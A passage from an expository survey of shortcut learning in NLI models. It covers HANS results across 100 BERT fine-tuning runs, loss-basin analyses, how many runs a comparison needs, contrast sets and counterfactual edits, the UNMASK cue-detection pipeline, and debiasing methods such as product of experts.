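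Two comparisons suggest that the grammatical change mattered. Shuffling the words of both sentences and attaching random labels brought no reliable improvement, though it could have taught BERT that words without order support no conclusion. Keeping the original premise and swapping only the hypothesis helped less, reaching 44% with 1,215 pairs. This is a little surprising, since these pairs also contain swapped sentences. It is possibly because the original premise often uses different words, which makes the pair weaker evidence against the overlap rule.

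BERT gained 18 points on the non-entailed subsequence pairs with the largest set but lost 14 on the entailed ones, so it mostly learned to answer "non-entailment" more often. On the lexical overlap pairs, it gained 45 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 19 on the entailed ones, a clear net gain.

Passives remained the main exception. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to 13% on the non-entailed passives but fell from 100% to 67% on the entailed ones. It was therefore more likely to answer "non-entailment" for entailed pairs than for non-entailed ones. Training on passive sentences instead of swapped ones left BERT at 1% on the non-entailed passives.

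The transfer to relative clauses is good evidence for Min and colleagues' view that BERT already had the grammar for them. The failure on passives is weaker evidence that BERT lacked the grammar for those, because 1,215 examples may have been too few.

### Skewed labels and other limits

Inoculation reveals little when one label dominates the stress test set, so Liu and colleagues left out the antonym set, whose pairs are all contradictions. A model that learned only to answer "contradiction" would appear to recover on that set, while its MNLI accuracy would collapse. This pattern would resemble the result for the numerical set, but it would not show whether the model had learned antonyms.

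The choice of training settings also favours recovery. For each number of examples, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which determine how strongly each example changes the model, and reported the one with the best stress-test accuracy. A practitioner without the test answers might get a lower score. This method also makes the failures on spelling and length mismatch more convincing, because even the best learning rate they tried wasn't enough for the model to recover.

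Inoculation may lower MNLI accuracy partly because the model trains on MNLI first and then on stress-test examples alone. McCoy and colleagues and Min and colleagues instead mixed the new pairs into the MNLI training data, so their models kept training on the original task. Mixing might therefore preserve accuracy that a model would lose under inoculation.

The tautology problem has a counterpart in reading comprehension. Liu and colleagues inoculated a question-answering model called BiDAF with 400 examples from Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. This closed over 60% of the gap but lowered performance on the original questions. The distracting sentence always comes last, so the model may have learned to ignore the end of the passage. Chen and Tanrikulu made a version with the sentences in random order to test for this shortcut in *Improving QA Model Performance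 with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024).

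## One hundred training runs of one model, scored on HANS

The HANS scores that McCoy and colleagues first published for BERT came from a single training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen repeated the training 100 times to find out how much such scores depend on chance. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT-base and went through the MNLI training data three times. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier added on top of BERT to output the label.

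### Similar on MNLI, far apart on HANS

On the 9,815 pairs of MNLI's matched development set, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They also made mostly the same mistakes. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 pairs right and the same 526 wrong. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, while two classifiers with 84% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on at most 73%.

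The table gives their accuracy on HANS in per cent. The standard deviation measures how far a typical copy was from the mean.

| HANS pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, entailed | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| Subsequence, entailed | 98 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Constituent, entailed | 96 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Overlap, non-entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence, non-entailed | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
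| Constituent, non-entailed | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

Accuracy varied even more on single constructions. It ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps, with a mean of 19%, from 4% to 76% on sentences like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", and from 14% to 70% on clauses introduced by "unless" or "if". No copy scored above 4% on non-entailed passives or above 3% on clauses joined by "or".

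The run in the original HANS paper scored 16% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, one standard deviation below the mean, and 0% on the swaps. Another run could have scored 66% on the swaps.

### How two rules can fit the same training data

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. Training can favour one rule over another only if the two give different answers on the training examples.

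Two hypothetical rules differ only in how they treat pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. For these pairs, the overlap rule always answers "entailment", while the grammar rule first checks who did what to whom.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Dataset | Overlap rule | Grammar rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finally she turned back to him | She turned to him | MNLI | Entailment | Entailment |
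| You outwitted me | You have never outwitted me | MNLI | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| Okay well I live in Carrollton | I have a house in Carrollton | MNLI | Non-entailment | Non-entailment |
| The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | HANS | Entailment | Non-entailment |

Only 261 MNLI training pairs contradict the overlap rule, so if the grammar rule gets every pair with complete overlap right, the two rules disagree on less than 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, they would disagree on six or seven pairs in the development set, where the best of the 100 copies got about 118 more pairs right than the worst. On HANS's subject-object swaps, the overlap rule scores 0% and the grammar rule 100%.

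McCoy, Min and Linzen offer a similar explanation. They think the loss has many local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves) and BERT has no strong built-in bias toward any of them, so the starting weights and the order of examples determine where a run ends up. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases, or training data that covers more constructions. The retraining experiment with swapped MNLI sentences supports the second suggestion, because runs that average 100% on the swaps can hardly differ from one another.

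In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), some runs settled on a rule based on either grammatical structure or linear word order, while others kept switching between the two. Accuracy on ordinary test examples was stable in both cases.

### Separate low-loss regions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues examined the same 100 copies in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They treated each copy's weights as the coordinates of a point and the loss as the height of the ground there. Two copies lie in the same low-loss region, or basin, if the ground doesn't rise on the straight line between them. Every point on that line is itself a model, with weights

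θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies and α runs from 0 to 1. Juneja and colleagues moved along the line in steps of a tenth and measured each mixed model's loss *L* on 512 MNLI validation pairs. The height of the barrier between the copies is the largest value of

*L*(θ) − [α*L*(θ₁) + (1 − α)*L*(θ₂)]

The distance between two copies was defined as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them. A clustering algorithm then divided the copies into two groups using only these distances, not the HANS scores.

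The 12 copies in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, and the 88 in the larger group averaged 30.1%. A copy's region is therefore related to how it handles overlap. The larger group's average is still well below the 50% expected from guessing, so that group is not free of the shortcut. Juneja and colleagues describe the larger group as aware of grammar but inclined towards the constituent heuristic, and the smaller group as treating sentences more like unordered sets of words.

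The regions explain only about 30% of the variance in scores, as estimated from the group means and standard deviations. Scores within the larger group have a standard deviation of 11 points, nearly as much as the 12 points for all 100 copies. The regions are also separate only along straight lines, since Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between them on which the loss stays almost constant.

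Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT 100 times on QQP to detect paraphrases and tested the resulting models on PAWS-QQP. These models also formed two groups, but their F1 scores on PAWS-QQP were close, at 0.436 and 0.424. F1 combines how many paraphrases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. A model that always answered "paraphrase" would score about 0.47 if 31% of the pairs are paraphrases, so neither group handles word order well. Juneja and colleagues doubt that PAWS captures the real difference between the two groups.

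The split into regions depends on the model and how it is fine-tuned. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but more pretraining, formed no clear groups and did better on the overlap pairs. In BERT, the groups mostly disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network, probably because all the runs then began full training from nearly the same point.

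Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the part of the network where the copies diverge. They took the ten copies that scored best on the overlap pairs and the ten that scored worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. This barely affected MNLI accuracy until more than three quarters of the layers came from the first copy. Beyond that point, joining a good copy to a bad one lowered accuracy, but joining two from the same group did not. The copies therefore process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers.

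Longer training might reduce the differences. In Juneja and colleagues' QQP runs, some copies near the boundary drifted into the larger region, but those near the centre of a region moved further in. However, Min, Yang and Wein report that fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for more than ten passes, instead of the usual three, significantly raised its HANS scores in all their settings.

### Why template sets magnify the differences

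In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several models ten times each and found similar instability on other stress tests. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on the numerical set of the NLI Stress Tests. The HANS figure is far below the 12 points in the table above because it averages all the categories, most of which are stable.

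To find the source of the instability, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. For *N* examples,

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ)

The variance term reflects how unpredictable each answer is on its own, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The covariance term reflects how often a run gets two examples right or wrong together, and adding more examples of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples and half of all runs get each one right. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs is 1.6 points. If each run gets either all the examples right or all of them wrong, it is 50 points.

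Most of the variance in HANS scores between runs comes from correlations between examples. If the examples varied independently, BERT's standard deviation would be 0.10 points instead of 1.51, so independent variation accounts for less than 1% of the variance, compared with more than half on MNLI. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between HANS examples, those from the same template formed clear blocks. The 30,000 pairs in HANS are therefore more like a few dozen questions when judging how reliable a score is. The score would be steadier with more templates, but not with more pairs from the existing ones.

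Choosing a better moment to stop training does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to pick the best saved version from each run and tested it on the remaining 20%. The mean rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51.

Covariance explains why the score for a whole category can jump from one run to the next, but not why one copy of the model learns a construction and another doesn't. A better explanation for that difference is that rival rules agree on nearly all MNLI examples.

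### The architecture or one trained copy

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data and how the weights are initialized. A score from a single run describes an artifact, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the procedure.

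The 100 runs help separate some failures caused by the training procedure from those particular to one copy. The failures on passives and on "or" come from the procedure, because every copy shares them. Some reliance on overlap does too. No copy scored below 93% on the entailed overlap pairs or above 55% on the non-entailed ones, so the gap was always at least 38 points. A score of 0% or 66% on subject-object swaps, however, is particular to one copy. Even the shared failures can't be attributed to the architecture alone, since all 100 copies had the same pretrained weights and training data.

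McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if someone also repeated the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Matched test accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Scores on HANS and the NLI Stress Tests varied much more. They also differed systematically between the five pretrained versions, so pretraining alone can affect a model's robustness.

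The MNLI score was little help in finding the robust copies. Its rank correlation with the HANS score was 0.07, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the copies in the same order and 0 that the rankings are unrelated. The MNLI score's correlation with the Stress Test for misspellings was around 0.4, but its correlation with most other Stress Tests was close to zero. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a single stress test result applies to one trained model, not to an architecture or a learning algorithm.

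### Larger models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has found large run-to-run differences in some bigger models, though on tests other than HANS. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes all the random choices, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they measured. Formatting may explain part of the second run's lower score, because that run failed to give the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

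Training outcomes can be more predictable for a larger model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the final layers of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights and retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups, one with accuracy near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25% or higher. But the larger model's runs also split into two groups when questions made up a smaller share of the data.

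Ordinary test scores can vary as well. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on RTE, an NLI dataset, or a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Safety scores also vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Pretraining seems steadier overall. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and describes the results as largely stable, with some exceptions.

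### How many runs a comparison needs

Comparing two methods by one run each is unreliable when scores vary this much. On the non-entailed overlap pairs, scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, so the difference between two runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two runs will differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time, and a method that is 10 points better on average would score lower in a single-run comparison about 28% of the time.

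A trend across several single runs can be equally misleading. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model once on each of four amounts of data, and its error seemed to fall steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew. With three new seeds for each amount, the average errors were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs *n* that each method needs:

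*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods. The constants are set for a 90% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. With σ = 12, detecting a 20-point difference takes 8 runs per method, a 10-point difference takes 31 and a 5-point difference takes 121. On MNLI, where σ = 0.24, two runs per method are enough to detect a one-point difference.

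The number of runs needed therefore depends on the test, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of it. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimates that detecting the same difference in a fairness measure for speech models would take 5 runs for ethnicity and 94 for accent, and warns that such figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The spread can also differ between methods. *UNMASK* reports that one debiasing method scored 51%, 75% and 37% on the non-entailed overlap pairs with three different seeds.

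Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate the uncertainty of a comparison between two methods. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the runs and of the test examples, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the methods each time. The spread of these differences shows how much the result depends on the particular runs and examples. If both methods start from the same pretrained models, the procedure keeps the matching runs together. For HANS, it would make sense to draw whole templates instead of single pairs, because a model tends to get the pairs from one template right or wrong together.

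## Editing one cue at a time: from contrast sets to UNMASK

Repeated training runs show how stable a model's HANS score is, but not why the model got it. A low score on a group of test examples is weak evidence that the model relies on the cue they share, because the examples usually share other features too. On HANS, for example, unfamiliar constructions may also lower the score.

A more direct test changes the cue in one example and leaves the rest alone. The subject matter and most of the wording stay the same, so a different answer must come from the edit. But many edits change several properties of a sentence at once, as the tautologies in the NLI Stress Tests do, and then it is unclear which property changed the answer.

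A model that relies on a cue can fail in two opposite ways. It can keep its old answer when an edit changes the correct label but leaves the cue in place, or change its answer when an edit removes the cue but preserves the label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) describes training on label-changing edits as a remedy for models that react too little, and training on label-preserving edits as a remedy for those that react too much.

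### Edits that change the label

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase of the premise. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction under SNLI's conventions. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" gave an entailment. After three crowd workers checked each pair, 8,193 pairs remained, 7,164 of them contradictions.

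ESIM's accuracy fell from 87.9% on SNLI's test set to 65.6% on the new pairs, and Decomposable Attention's fell from 84.7% to 51.9%. The new pairs are easier for people, with an estimated human accuracy of 94% compared with 88% on SNLI. Both models did very well on synonyms, where the two sentences are nearly identical and the correct label is entailment. They did badly on ordinal numbers such as "fifth" and "16th", where ESIM scored 21% and Decomposable Attention 2%.

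This pattern fits a reliance on word overlap, but missing knowledge about which words exclude each other explains much of it, since a model without it has little except the matching words to go on. ESIM correctly labeled 40% of the contradictions whose two contrasting words had never appeared together in a training contradiction, and 98.5% of those whose words had done so at least 100 times. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet scored 83.5% on the whole set.

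For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers make freer edits to 2,500 SNLI pairs. They rewrote the premise to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the hypothesis, so each original pair had four edited versions. For example, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

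The revised premises are a good test for cues in the hypothesis because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. A hypothesis-only classifier must label the original pair and both revisions the same way. If it is right about the original, it is wrong about both revisions, and if it is wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of them. With accuracy *a* on the originals, it should score (1 − *a*)/2 on the revisions. The classifier that Kaushik and colleagues trained scored 69.0% on the originals, so its expected score on the revisions was 15.5%, and it scored 15.4%.

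After training on all of SNLI, BERT scored 90.4% on the originals and 54.3% on the revised premises. By the same formula, it would have scored about 5% on the revised premises if it had used only the hypothesis, so it often took the premise into account. With only 1,670 training pairs, it scored 72.2% and 39.7%, respectively. Some of the drop may occur because the revised premises are harder, since BERT reached only 66.3% on them after training on 3,300 revised premises.

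In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues recommended that the people who build a dataset also edit some of its test examples. A contrast set is a group of edited versions of one example. The edits are small, usually change the label and preserve any misleading cues. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, not including SNLI or MNLI, and most edits took one to three minutes.

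They also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every edit right. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original test, 71.1% on the edited examples and 59.0% on consistency. They tested a grammar parser with edits that change which word a phrase modifies. For example, changing "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the last phrase modify "demanded" instead of "talks". The parser was consistent on only 17.3% of these sets, so it rarely changed its analysis when the phrase changed.

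The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets and lost at most seven points on the edited examples, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' larger drops. They warned that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A failure reveals a weakness, but a pass doesn't rule one out, because nobody can write every possible edit. A failure also doesn't show which cue the model followed.

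Label-changing edits are less successful as training data. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs that included edits scored 64.6% on revised premises, compared with 44.6% when trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, but its SNLI accuracy was 4.3 points lower. Joshi and He found that the crowd workers' edits had strengthened two familiar cues, the link between negation and contradiction and the link between high overlap and entailment. Models trained on the edits scored 55.7% on MNLI pairs that have a negation word in the hypothesis but aren't contradictions, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs. On the negation Stress Test, they scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5%. Both kinds of training left accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs below 10%.

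The edits also covered too few kinds of change. If every edit turns "eating" into "drinking", a model can learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from "two" to "three". Joshi and He found that a model trained only on edits that insert words had 55.0% accuracy on edits that change a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on ordinary pairs.

### Edits that keep the label

The simplest label-preserving test adds a cue the researchers already know about. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for written medical cases. Some training cases contained an early suggestion of the diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time. At test time, adding a wrong suggestion without any new clinical evidence lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 37.0%. A training method designed to discourage reliance on suggestions raised accuracy with wrong suggestions to 45.2%, still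 23 points below the same model's accuracy without suggestions.

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search for unknown cues in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026. Their program finds cues in a dataset, removes them from examples and measures how a trained model responds. The word "never" goes through it as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives 5,000 MNLI training pairs without their labels, 40 at a time. It proposes up to five surface patterns per batch and writes each as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, including "never", "no" and "didn't".
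2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. This reduces 625 patterns to 172.
3. The program tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label, first on 70% of the pairs and then on the other 30%. The negation words occur in 31.6% of contradictions and about 14% of other pairs, or odds of 0.46 and 0.16. The odds ratio is 2.86. This figure belongs to the whole list, not to "never" alone. The ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, coverage and precision go on to the next step.
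4. The program checks whether the trained model answers "contradiction" more often for non-contradictions with a negation word than for pairs without one. All ten patterns passed this step for both BERT and RoBERTa. Because it compares different groups of examples, it doesn't yet show that the cue caused the answers.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the cue without changing the label. The code from the first step confirms that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
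6. The program measures the shift in the model's probability for the label associated with the cue:

Δ*p* = *p*(contradiction | edited pair) − *p*(contradiction | original pair)

Suppose the premise is "You outwitted me" and the hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me". Changing the hypothesis to "You failed to outwit me" removes "never" but keeps the contradiction. If the model's probability for contradiction then falls from 95% to 87%, the shift is −8 points. The model counts as using a cue if the average shift is below −3 points and a paired *t*-test gives *p* < 0.01. For the negation list, BERT's average shift over 421 pairs was −7.9 points.

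### Which cues BERT and RoBERTa used

By this criterion, BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. The table gives BERT's average shift in percentage points.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Shift for BERT | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
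| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
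| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words such as "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

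Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a cue can be strongly linked to a label without a model using it. This evidence is weak, since BERT's shift of −7.4 points was larger than its shifts on two of the cues it was found to use. The test failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The result for RoBERTa is more convincing, because its shifts on the three cues that only BERT used were under three points.

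"Never" appears in five of the ten patterns, so the program often can't remove it without removing other cues too. In one pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o dropped "all" twice from the premise and rewrote "no one knows this construction style" as "this construction style is unknown". The edit removed four cues, so the measured shift can't be divided among them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each shift as an upper limit on the contribution of a single cue. They ran a stricter test only on a dataset of toxic comments, removing one cue and keeping the others. In that test, one of the dataset's ten cues no longer had a significant effect on BERT.

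The same edit also shows the opposite problem. In the new hypothesis, the temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. Because "cannot" isn't on the list of 21 words, the code marks the negation as removed, although a model might treat "cannot" just as it treats "not".

Edits that change the correct label are a greater concern. Language models make mistakes when checking labels, so a person reviewed 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. Even a model without shortcuts should then give contradiction a lower probability. If 10% of the edits completely changed the label, a perfect model's average shift would be about −10 points, a larger drop than BERT's −7.9 for the negation list. The actual effect is probably smaller because the five cases were borderline.

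The choice of examples also makes a negative shift more likely. The edited pairs come from the training data and already have the label associated with the cue, so the model probably starts with high confidence, and any unfamiliar wording might lower it. Edits of similar size that keep "never" would show how much of the shift comes from unfamiliar wording. RoBERTa's results serve as a partial control, since it received the same edits as BERT and hardly responded to three of the cues. Flaws in the edits therefore can't easily explain BERT's response to those three, but they may explain some of the shift on cues that affected both models.

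### Training a model to ignore a cue

Debiasing methods try to reduce a model's reliance on cues during training. In one of them, product of experts, a small model first learns to predict the label from the cues alone. The main model then trains alongside it, and the loss depends on the product of their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*<sub>main</sub>(*y*) × *p*<sub>cue</sub>(*y*)

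Suppose there are two labels, the cue model gives entailment 90% because of high overlap, and the main model is undecided. The product is 90% for entailment. If the pair is an entailment, the error is 10%, so the main model learns little from it. If it isn't, the error is 90%, and the training signal to the main model is nine times as strong. The main model thus learns mostly from examples where the cue suggests the wrong label. At test time, researchers use the main model without the cue model.

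Reweighting by group has a similar aim. It sorts the training pairs by label and by whether a cue is present, then gives pairs in rare groups more weight. In MNLI, 76% of the pairs with certain negation words are contradictions, so each of the other pairs with those words would need about 3.2 times the weight of a contradiction to make the two total weights equal.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried several methods, using the cues they had found to define the groups. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong, and LEACE erases information about the cues from the model's internal representations. The table gives BERT's average accuracy on HANS over three runs, in per cent. The entailed column can be calculated from the others because entailed pairs make up half of HANS.

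| Training | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Entailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 99 | 52.4 |
| Product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 95 | 63.8 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 93 | 65.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 34.2 | 25.5 | 34.0 | 85 | 58.2 |
| LEACE | 50.2 | 35.8 | 34.3 | 75 | 57.3 |

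Product of experts with group weights had the best total score, but it got only 19% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Most of its gain came from the overlap pairs, where scores varied widely between runs.

LEACE scored highest on non-entailed subsequences, but it also mislabeled about a quarter of the entailed pairs as non-entailment. Just Train Twice also did better on non-entailed subsequences and worse on entailed pairs, but to a lesser degree. Ravuru and Srivastava state that every method except LEACE kept entailed accuracy above 97%, which is inconsistent with their own totals.

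Finding the right cues accounts for only part of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, Ravuru and Srivastava applied product of experts to a list of single words associated with each label. Such a list can't represent word overlap, yet BERT's HANS score rose to 60.5%. This increase was about 70% of the gain they got from product of experts with their own cues. A stronger pretrained model helped more than any debiasing method. RoBERTa scored 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.6% with the best one.

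### Whether gains on HANS carry over

Ravuru and Srivastava tested the models on six other sets: MNLI's two development sets, SNLI, and the three parts of Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to fool existing models. Product of experts with group weights raised BERT's HANS score by 12.6 points, while its SNLI accuracy went from 80.1% to 80.0%. The version without group weights scored between 23% and 30% on the parts of Adversarial NLI, below the 33% expected from guessing.

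A weaker response to edited cues doesn't guarantee a better HANS score either. Retraining only BERT's final layer on groups of equal size reduced the average probability shift after cue removal by 62%, but it did not improve the HANS score and lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points. Perhaps the model had become less confident, which makes every shift smaller.

*Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures* (Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues, 2020) compared methods aimed at different cues. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent over five runs. The HANS columns average accuracy on the entailed and non-entailed pairs, and MNLI Hard contains pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

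| Training | MNLI | HANS: overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent | MNLI Hard | Stress Test: negation | Stress Test: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2 | 62.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap cues | 82.6 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis cues | 83.3 | 66.6 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 77.8 | 55.2 | 59.7 |
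| Sentence structure added | 84.4 | 69.8 | 53.5 | 58.3 | 75.9 | 56.3 | 60.2 |

Product of experts helped most on the sets that test the cue it targeted. When it targeted overlap, it gained 16 points on HANS's subsequence pairs but lost two on MNLI Hard. When it targeted the hypothesis, it gained 2.5 points on MNLI Hard and only one on the subsequence pairs. Neither version changed the Stress Test scores much. The overlap version was unlikely to help on the overlap Stress Test, because that test's tautologies lower overlap instead of raising it.

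The last row shows Moosavi and colleagues' method, which adds to each training sentence a list of who did what to whom and doesn't target any particular cue. With this method, BERT improved slightly on every set in the table, but RoBERTa didn't benefit, and its accuracy on the subsequence pairs fell from 64.6% to 61.8%.

Product of experts also depends on the training data containing the cue. Moosavi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SWAG, a dataset in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a situation. A classifier that used only word overlap scored 26%, about the same as guessing, so a cue model would have had nothing to learn. BERT scored 81.1% on the ordinary SWAG questions, but only 27.7% when one of the wrong continuations repeated the opening sentence with its subject and object swapped. BERT strongly preferred matching words even though the SWAG labels didn't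 reward this, so the preference probably came from elsewhere, such as pretraining. Adding sentence structure to the training data raised accuracy on the altered questions to 47.1%.

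## Prompted language models on the same tests

Most of the models discussed so far learned NLI from MNLI or a similar dataset, so researchers could look for the source of a shortcut by counting training pairs. A large language model can take the same tests with only an instruction, such as to decide whether a hypothesis is true, false or undetermined given a premise. Its answers may depend on anything in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the shortcuts of prompted models to pretraining text, instruction tuning and any worked examples in the prompt. Outsiders can usually inspect only the worked examples.

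The wording and layout of the prompt also affect the result. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which removing the colon from "Passage:" made performance unstable, and others in which reordering the same worked examples took a model from near the best published results to random guessing. A score therefore applies to a model together with a prompt, much as a fine-tuned model's HANS score applies to one training run.

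### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, ran the largest early comparison. They tested eight models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro, three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, ChatGLM3-6B and Mistral-7B. Their benchmark, Shortcut Suite, compares accuracy on 3,000 ordinary MNLI pairs, balanced by label, with accuracy on six other sets:

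- Three sets contain 3,000 HANS pairs each, one set per heuristic.
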